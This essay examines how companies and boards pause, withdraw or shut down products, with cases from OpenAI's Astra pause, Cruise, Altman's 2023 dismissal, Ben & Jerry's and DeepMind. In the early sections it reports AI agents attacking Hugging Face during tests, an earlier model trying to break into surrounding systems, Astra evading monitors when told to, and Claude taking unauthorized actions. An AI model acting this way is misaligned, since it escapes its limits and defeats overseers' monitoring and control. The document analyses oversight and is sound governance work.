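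The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had specified none in advance, and continued some Astra training under controls it introduced in August. Not For Private Gain described these controls as "improvised at the moment of need". OpenAI could answer that they were the safeguards the framework called for. Either way, OpenAI wrote its own conditions for resuming development. A board could prevent this by approving the conditions itself.

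The early finding about Astra turned out to be right. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on this too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have acted 25 days later.

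The pause ended on 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Restricting access in this way is a milder measure than a pause.

Anthropic also paused some work that summer. In August it argued that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by September, and the rest was waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

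Both companies relied on research staff to carry out their pauses, and staff can often act faster than directors. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The system only helps if they do pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Directors can ask for a drill and for a count of how often staff have overridden an alert.

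### Closure: Cruise in 2023 and 2024

Cruise was a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day and did not mention the dragging. They played a video of the accident, but a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

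Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive and co-founder, resigned on 19 November, and the company dismissed nine senior people in December. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with human safety drivers. But on 10 December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It said expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

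The state imposed the first stop, Cruise's management extended it, and GM, which owned about 90% of Cruise, ended the business. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, and the other directors could hardly have kept the company going without GM's money.

Cruise's accident alone did not require closure. The company corrected the software in November 2023 with a recall of 950 cars. Its failure to give officials a full account did more lasting damage, because it needed their permission to operate. An AI board considering closure therefore needs to know whether the technical fault can be repaired and whether it can trust what managers say about the repair.

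Closure is the hardest measure to reverse, since staff leave and a rival may take the market. It also does not get rid of the technology. GM, for example, planned to use Cruise's technology and engineers in its own driver-assistance systems.

### What changes when the product is a model

In one respect, an AI company can withdraw its product more easily than Johnson & Johnson, which had to retrieve 31 million bottles. The AI company can switch off access to a model that runs on its own computers. But if it has published the model file, it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

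A company that withdraws a model still has the file and needs to protect it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved versions of Astra, restricted access to them, monitored the model whenever it used tools, and required new alignment tests before making it broadly available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI went further by deactivating an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported.

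Rivals may also sell an equivalent. In its safety framework, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

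In other industries, as in AI, a stop by one company achieves less when its rivals' products have the same fault. Patients who stopped taking Vioxx could switch to Bextra, a similar drug made by Pfizer, until Pfizer withdrew that too in April 2005. Waymo's robotaxis kept driving in San Francisco after Cruise's had stopped, but they did not share the fault in Cruise's software.

The argument about rivals is therefore strongest for misuse. A criminal who cannot use one company's model for hacking may find another that is just as good. The argument is weaker for accidents caused by a company's own models. If OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity tests in June, its agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face in July, whatever its rivals were doing.

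A delay can provide useful time even when the risk is misuse. Anthropic expected other developers to have models like Mythos Preview before long, and OpenAI released Astra five months after the April announcement. But people using Astra could not exploit the software flaws that Anthropic's partners had repaired by then.

A pause can also give a company time to test and improve the model itself. OpenAI designed a test based on the Hugging Face attack and ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

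OpenAI released Astra although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had not been able to complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. OpenAI's own tests, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), had found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. A longer pause might have produced an answer to the institute's question, but only if someone had made that answer a condition of release.

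### Matching the measure to the evidence

The evidence a board needs depends on how much the measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose delaying a release by a month costs $500 million and would prevent a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 20,000. Closing a company worth $1.5 trillion to prevent the same disaster is worth it only if the chance is above 15%. If a rival's model would cause the disaster half the time anyway, each measure prevents half as much harm, and the thresholds double to 1 in 10,000 and 30%.

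Directors will rarely know these chances with any precision, but the difference between the thresholds is large enough to guide them. They could proceed as follows:

1. Find out where the danger comes from. If outsiders might misuse the model, restrict their access. If the model itself misbehaves or someone might steal it, restrict its use inside the company too.
2. If the danger is severe and the company cannot rule it out, order a release hold or pause the work concerned without waiting for proof.
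3. Before the order takes effect, write down which results would end it, who outside management will confirm them and when the board will review the matter.
4. If managers have a harmless explanation for a warning, pay for a test that could disprove it. Keep the restrictions in place until the result arrives if a mistake could cause irreversible harm.
5. Withdraw a model already in use if it has caused serious harm that the company cannot promptly prevent from recurring, or if good evidence shows that it makes such harm much more likely. Tell the authorities everything the company knows about the harm.
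6. Pause training across the company if the fault lies in methods or controls that several models share.
7. Propose closure only if no repair would make it acceptable to continue, and decide beforehand what will happen to the model files.

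## Removing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

A board deciding whether to hold a release or pause training relies on its managers to describe the danger honestly. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors concluded that they could not rely on their chief executive, Sam Altman, and used their legal right to dismiss him. He was back in the job within five days, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats.

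### Six directors and four votes

In *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, Confino (2023) pointed out that the nonprofit's board, which then controlled all of OpenAI, could fire Altman without consent from anyone, even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion.

Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it an effective veto over certain "Major Decisions", including a merger or dissolution of the business, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Dismissing the chief executive does not seem to have been one of these decisions, so the directors could remove Altman without Microsoft's agreement, but they probably needed it to merge or close the company.

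At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, who had worked for several of Musk's companies; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and owned no stake in the company: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

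These departures made the dismissal possible. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He and the three independent directors had four votes, which was a majority on the board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine.

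OpenAI's bylaws, adopted in January 2016, let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Altman and Brockman therefore could not block the decision by refusing to sign, as they could have under Delaware's default rules.

### The evidence against Altman

Toner testified that one starting point was when Sutskever confided his own concerns about Altman, according to Fortune (2026). The independent directors then asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent a similar memo about Brockman.

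Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman. He testified that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One of her complaints concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Futurism reported that Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and that Altman told the directors it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

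Sutskever had not checked the story. He never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Other claims in the memo had even less support. For example, Murati told him why Altman had left an earlier job, but she had heard it from a colleague, whom Sutskever did not question. Asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of doing so.

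The directors also had their own experience of Altman. Toner gave examples in a May 2024 interview, transcribed in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*:

- OpenAI did not tell the board in advance that it was launching ChatGPT in November 2022. The directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
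- He gave them inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that discussed criticism of OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to force her off the board.

Toner said Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident, but after years of this the four directors could no longer believe what he told them. Some of the explanations were reasonable. He called ChatGPT a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Sutskever voted with Toner, but he thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like hers, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

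The directors had good grounds for distrust, because people in several positions had come to doubt Altman's word. Even Zilis, who considered him a friend, testified that incidents during her time on the board had made her worry about his candour. But much of the written evidence came through one executive, and the directors had not tested it. That evidence was enough to convince people who already distrusted Altman, but it might not have convinced others.

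### Five days

The directors told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that they wanted her to become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded as if "she had been run over by a truck".

The directors told Altman he was fired in a video call around noon California time and announced it immediately. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job at the company. He resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and several other researchers.

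By Saturday Microsoft was preparing an alternative, a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Its lawyers drew up the papers and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and unvested shares.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that without Altman the company would be destroyed, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but he did not think it was true in this case.

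The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He remembered discussing it on a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said he was "very unhappy" about the idea while the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

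On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted to bring them back, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, as Fortune (2023) reported.

On Monday 20 November, about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

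The remaining directors negotiated a new board with Altman on Tuesday, and he discussed candidates with Microsoft's executives by text message. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* identified Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, as the person Scott rejected in those words. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene because of her ties to a competitor, and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

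The old board won some concessions. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman wrote to staff that the company "didn't lose a single employee" (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). He rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after the directors removed him.

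### Competing accounts

The people involved have given different reasons for the dismissal, and nearly all of them had something at stake.

| Who | Reason given for the dismissal | Why to treat the account with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley | Altman's dishonesty, his resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives | They voted for the dismissal and lost their seats |
| Sutskever | Altman's lying and his habit of setting executives against one another | He changed sides within three days and still had a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 |
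| WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal | A loss of trust between the board and Altman | A committee of the new board hired it |
| Taylor and Summers | The same as WilmerHale | They joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back |
| Scott | Sutskever's disagreements with Altman | He worked for OpenAI's largest investor and wrote two days after the event |

WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They criticised the directors for acting quickly and for failing to warn important partners, hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, *Sam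 Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). OpenAI did not publish the full report.

Both sides can cite these findings. Conduct may justify a dismissal without requiring one, and the lawyers did not conclude that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman. They also found that the public statement about his candour accurately described the board's reasons. But the new directors unanimously concluded that he should stay.

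The dispute became public again in May 2024. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (The Star, 2024) reports that Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they stood by the decision to remove Altman, because the board had a duty to provide independent oversight. The Decoder reported that they accused Altman of encouraging a "toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found him "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact. Both pairs may have accurately described their own experience, since Altman had strong reasons to be open with new directors while their lawyers were investigating him.

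The trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026 added testimony under oath. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever stood by his charge that Altman had shown a pattern of lying, although he had signed the letter calling for the board to resign. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. This is fairly strong evidence for the old board's main complaint, because both witnesses had helped to remove Altman and then supported his return. However, both now compete with him through their own AI companies.

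Microsoft's executives pointed to personal conflict instead. In an email of 19 November 2023, published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), Scott attributed the dismissal to Sutskever, who had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported Nadella's testimony that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies". A personal quarrel may well have played a part, but it does not explain why three directors who did not work for Altman also voted against him.

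Musk lost the case. The jury had to decide his claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, so its verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

### How far safety was the reason

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This contradicts news reports from a few days after the dismissal, which suggested that a research advance in mathematical reasoning, called Q*, had alarmed the board. The directors did not order a pause in releases or training, and OpenAI's models stayed on sale throughout.

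Safety was still an indirect reason. The directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the risks of OpenAI's technology. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher, according to Piedmont Exedra. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", as Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work as well as people can.)

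These statements are compatible with WilmerHale's findings. If directors think a chief executive lied about whether a model needed a safety review, they may have no evidence that the model is dangerous, but they cannot rely on him to tell them when a later model is dangerous. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, went further and told the jury that a board could not accept an unreviewed release and a false statement about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

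The episode is therefore better evidence about replacing a chief executive than about stopping a dangerous model. Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors gave way because they saw no safety problem serious enough to justify the end of the company. If test results had shown an immediate danger, the directors might have held out longer, and more employees might have supported them. But employees would still have been free to leave and join Microsoft.

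### The unexplained reason

The directors' single sentence about candour did not explain what Altman had done. Nadella had to decide what Microsoft would do without knowing, and employees decided whether to sign the letter mostly without having seen the evidence. The directors had given Murati a fuller explanation. AIChief's *Mira Murati’s deposition* describes text messages in which she told Altman early on Monday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons".

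A fuller explanation might have helped on Friday, before loyalty to Altman hardened. The directors could have mentioned the Startup Fund, for example, without exposing anyone who had spoken to them in confidence. The GPT-4 Turbo episode would have been more persuasive, since it concerned safety, but they had not confirmed it and would have had to reveal Murati's part in it. If Altman or Kwon had given a different account, the directors would have looked careless.

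The dismissal would probably have failed even if the board had explained it. Most of the allegations have been public since 2024, and Altman is still chief executive. WilmerHale's lawyers had far more evidence than the employees could have read in a weekend, and the new board kept him anyway. An explanation would have worked better after an inquiry had tested the evidence.

The directors avoided an inquiry because they feared how Altman would respond. Toner said they had kept their plans secret for this reason (Anderson, 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). An investigation would have given him time to rally staff and investors, and perhaps to persuade one of the four directors. This fear was reasonable, since Sutskever changed his mind within three days. But Sutskever also testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". The directors could have interviewed a few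 of the people named in the memo without announcing an investigation, though each conversation would have increased the risk of a leak.

### The successor

The directors wrote in their announcement that they expected a "seamless transition" under Murati. They had given her less than a day to prepare and had no firm commitment from her to stay in the job if the staff rebelled. They may have assumed that she wanted Altman gone, since she had supplied much of the evidence against him, but by Sunday she was trying to rehire him.

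After that, every change of leader weakened the board. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly declined the job before Shear accepted it. Dozens of employees announced their resignations when he did. The board was asking staff to follow someone they did not know, and he planned to open an investigation into the dismissal he was supposed to defend.

Asking Murati for her support in advance could have made a large difference. If she had agreed to stay and had told employees that she shared the directors' concerns, the senior executives would at least have been divided. If she had been unwilling, the directors would have learned of her doubts before acting. An outsider recruited beforehand would have been less useful, because employees were loyal to the people they worked with.

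The board made a smaller mistake of the same kind with Brockman. The directors removed him as chairman and announced that he would stay at the company, apparently without his agreement. He left within hours, which gave other senior researchers someone besides Altman to follow.

### The employees' money

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put this sale at risk. Microsoft estimated that taking on the staff would cost $25 billion, or more than $32 million each if divided equally among 770 employees, which gives a rough idea of what they had at stake. The independent directors owned no shares, so they were free to ignore the price, but they were also asking employees to risk losses that they themselves would not share.

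According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. It is impossible to say how many of the 745 signatories acted for money, out of loyalty to Altman, for Campbell's reason, or because their colleagues had signed.

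The directors could have waited until the share sale was complete. Employees would then have had their cash, and some would have had less reason to fight the chief executive's removal. But they would still have owned unsold or unvested shares. The buyers might also have had grounds to complain that the board had let them buy at an $86 billion valuation while planning to remove him.

Waiting might also have lost the directors their majority. Toner believed that Altman was already trying to force her off the board. If he had replaced her with an ally, his opponents would have had only three of the six votes, and a tie would have kept him in office. The directors may therefore have been right not to wait, but they could have tried to find out whether the sale would go ahead without him. Thrive completed it after he returned.

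### The partner that could hire the staff

A mass resignation is usually hard to organise because each employee has to find another job and may lose money by leaving. Microsoft removed much of this difficulty by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to come. Employees then risked very little by signing the letter, since they would keep their jobs and shares if the board gave way and could move to Microsoft with the same colleagues if it did not.

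The directors might have avoided the offer by talking to Nadella first. He testified that someone from the board should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Just after the dismissal, he told an interviewer that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He testified that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he feared they would otherwise go to a competitor.

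If that was his main worry, a few days' notice and a successor whom the staff trusted might have persuaded him to support the change, or at least to wait. But he might equally have warned Altman, who had been his main contact at OpenAI for years. Telling him early would have been a real risk for the directors, but probably a better one than leaving Microsoft to choose its response in a weekend. Without Microsoft's offer, some employees would still have left for Google or a new company founded by Altman, but in smaller groups and on less certain terms, so the threat to the board would have been weaker.

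The offer also undermined the strongest argument for letting OpenAI collapse. Toner's answer to the executives made sense only if destroying the company would stop or slow its work. But Microsoft had the computers, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, "it all just doesn't disappear". The same researchers could have kept building the same kind of models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no say.

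## When mission directors and owners disagree: Ben and Jerry's and DeepMind

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the company depended on Microsoft for money and computers, but Microsoft had no vote on the board. Two other companies had a similar split between the people protecting a mission and the owner funding it. Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, had directors whom its owner had promised not to remove. The founders of DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, spent seven years seeking comparable protection from Google. Both owners have prevailed so far, though by very different means.

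### Unilever's promise in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes as well as to sell ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and became its only stockholder. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share control with an independent board, on terms that Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

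Ben and Jerry's board had 11 seats, and Unilever filled two. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of the nine requested it. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any licence of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand, and it decided how to divide the company's charitable giving.

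Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. Every employee ultimately reported to the chief executive, so the directors needed Unilever's appointee to carry out their decisions. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 to keep open a Vermont factory that the chief executive had proposed to close.

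### Ice cream in the West Bank

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Avi Zinger had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and the company said it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors, led by chair Anuradha Mittal, had insisted on this over Unilever's objections. But the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors told NBC News that this was not their position.

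The directors' authority to impose a boycott was open to dispute. The 2000 agreement allowed the social mission to evolve only in line with its history, and the charter called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter think a boycott was inconsistent with both provisions. The directors could answer that the charter also included the aim to "eliminate injustices" in international communities, and that the agreement gave them an express veto over trademark licences.

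At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did some Unilever investors. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business and the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, which let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely.

The board sued Unilever in July, after the transfer had closed, and a federal judge denied its request for an emergency order. The two sides settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever then rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had withheld payments and censored the company's statements about Gaza.

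### New owner, new directors

The directors also accused Unilever of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, in March 2025 for supporting the ice cream company's activism. Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and complained that its trustees were resisting an audit. Greenfield resigned in protest that September, after 47 years. Cohen started a campaign to "free" the company.

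In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum. Around the same time Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the owner's two appointees. Unilever had agreed that it could not vote the independent directors out, but Magnum removed them by changing the rules on who could serve.

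On 21 August 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments.

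Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*). Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. On 4 September, Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of breaching her fiduciary duties and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Her lawyers called the counterclaims intimidation, and she is suing separately for defamation.

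### Fried's argument against mission directors

Jesse Fried thinks investors in OpenAI and Anthropic should take Ben & Jerry's as a warning. He and Reiter made the case in their May 2026 paper, and Fried's *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (2026), an article in the Wall Street Journal, brought it to a wider audience in July. The argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want a return, but let other people sacrifice that return for the good of humanity.
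2. These people choose their own successors. Neither the investors nor the public can dismiss them, so they are "agents without principals".
3. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity as they can measure profit, so a company cannot reward these people for achieving it.
4. Without accountability or incentives, they may do too little for the mission, or they may impose large losses on investors in its name.
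5. A costly decision may also backfire and leave the mission worse off. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".
6. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both suffered it, and they are two of only three companies that have tried the arrangement.
7. Investors should therefore want the power to remove such people, and the public should not count on them for protection.

The evidence for large losses at Unilever is weaker than the paper suggests. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the boycott announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than 0.1% of Unilever's roughly $150 billion value. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and caused it years of trouble, but nobody has separated its effect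 from that of other factors.

The claim that the boycott backfired is stronger. If the directors had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling the ice cream under a licence that the company could decline to renew. Now he owns the business, though not the English-language trademarks.

Fried and Reiter admit that they argue from very few cases. They discuss Hershey, the chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, where a charitable trust or foundation controls a listed business without such disputes. In both cases the charity needs the company's profits to fund its work, so it usually wants what investors want. An AI company's mission, by contrast, may require it to give up profits. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

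### Replies to Fried

One reply is that stockholders can sometimes remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter partly accept this, since they praise the power of a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders to overrule its trust. They expect the threat of being overruled to keep trustees reasonable, and doubt that investors would use this power "when humanity is actually at risk". This seems optimistic, because the two sides in a safety dispute would probably disagree about whether humanity was at risk.

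Their paper also assumed that a stock market listing would dilute the founders' influence and make it easier for other investors to remove the trust. Stokel-Walker reported that the founders instead kept a narrow majority of the votes on general matters. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the power protects outside investors less than Fried supposed.

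Another reply is that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may intervene only on safety and security, whereas Ben & Jerry's directors could present almost any political question as part of a social mission. Fried and Reiter answer that many AI projects raise safety issues, so the committee's veto could reach very far. They have a point, since by their account the state attorneys general treat everything the committee's members do or decide as a safety and security issue. But a committee that halts a model will usually rely on a test or an incident that outside experts can examine, while no test can settle whether selling ice cream in the West Bank contradicts a brand's values.

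The most important difference is what the public stands to lose. If Ben & Jerry's directors had never acted, no catastrophe would have followed. Delaying an AI model does so little harm compared with a catastrophe that directors could order thousands of mistaken delays for every one that prevents a disaster and still do more good than harm. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity in a way that ice cream cannot, and say they do not know whether guardians at OpenAI are good for society.

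This reply works only if the delay lasts. If staff take the model's design to a rival, or the owner replaces the directors and releases the model anyway, investors lose money and nobody is safer. Fried's argument is therefore much more persuasive as a warning about stops that fail than as a reason to have nobody who can order one.

Other critics worry that mission directors will never try. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that AI companies with quite different legal structures "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". DeepMind's history fits Lévesque's view better than Fried's.

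### DeepMind's search for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

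Google never named the board's members. A former employee told the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the board had never convened, but the journalist Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* describes a single meeting in 2015. By either account, the board did not become a working check on Google.

The founders then asked for a separate legal structure. According to the Journal, one proposal was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would keep paying for the research and receive an exclusive licence to the results, but could not use them for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for a separation, and the talks gained momentum in 2020. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. A council made up mostly of Google executives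 would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Google had a commercial reason to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and its parent waived about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind while giving up control of it. The founders could have threatened to leave with their researchers, but they would have needed someone else to cover the same costs.

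In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, according to *Time*. They were about 5% of the staff, a far smaller share than the one that had forced OpenAI's directors to give way. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, the uses DeepMind's founders had tried to rule out by contract.

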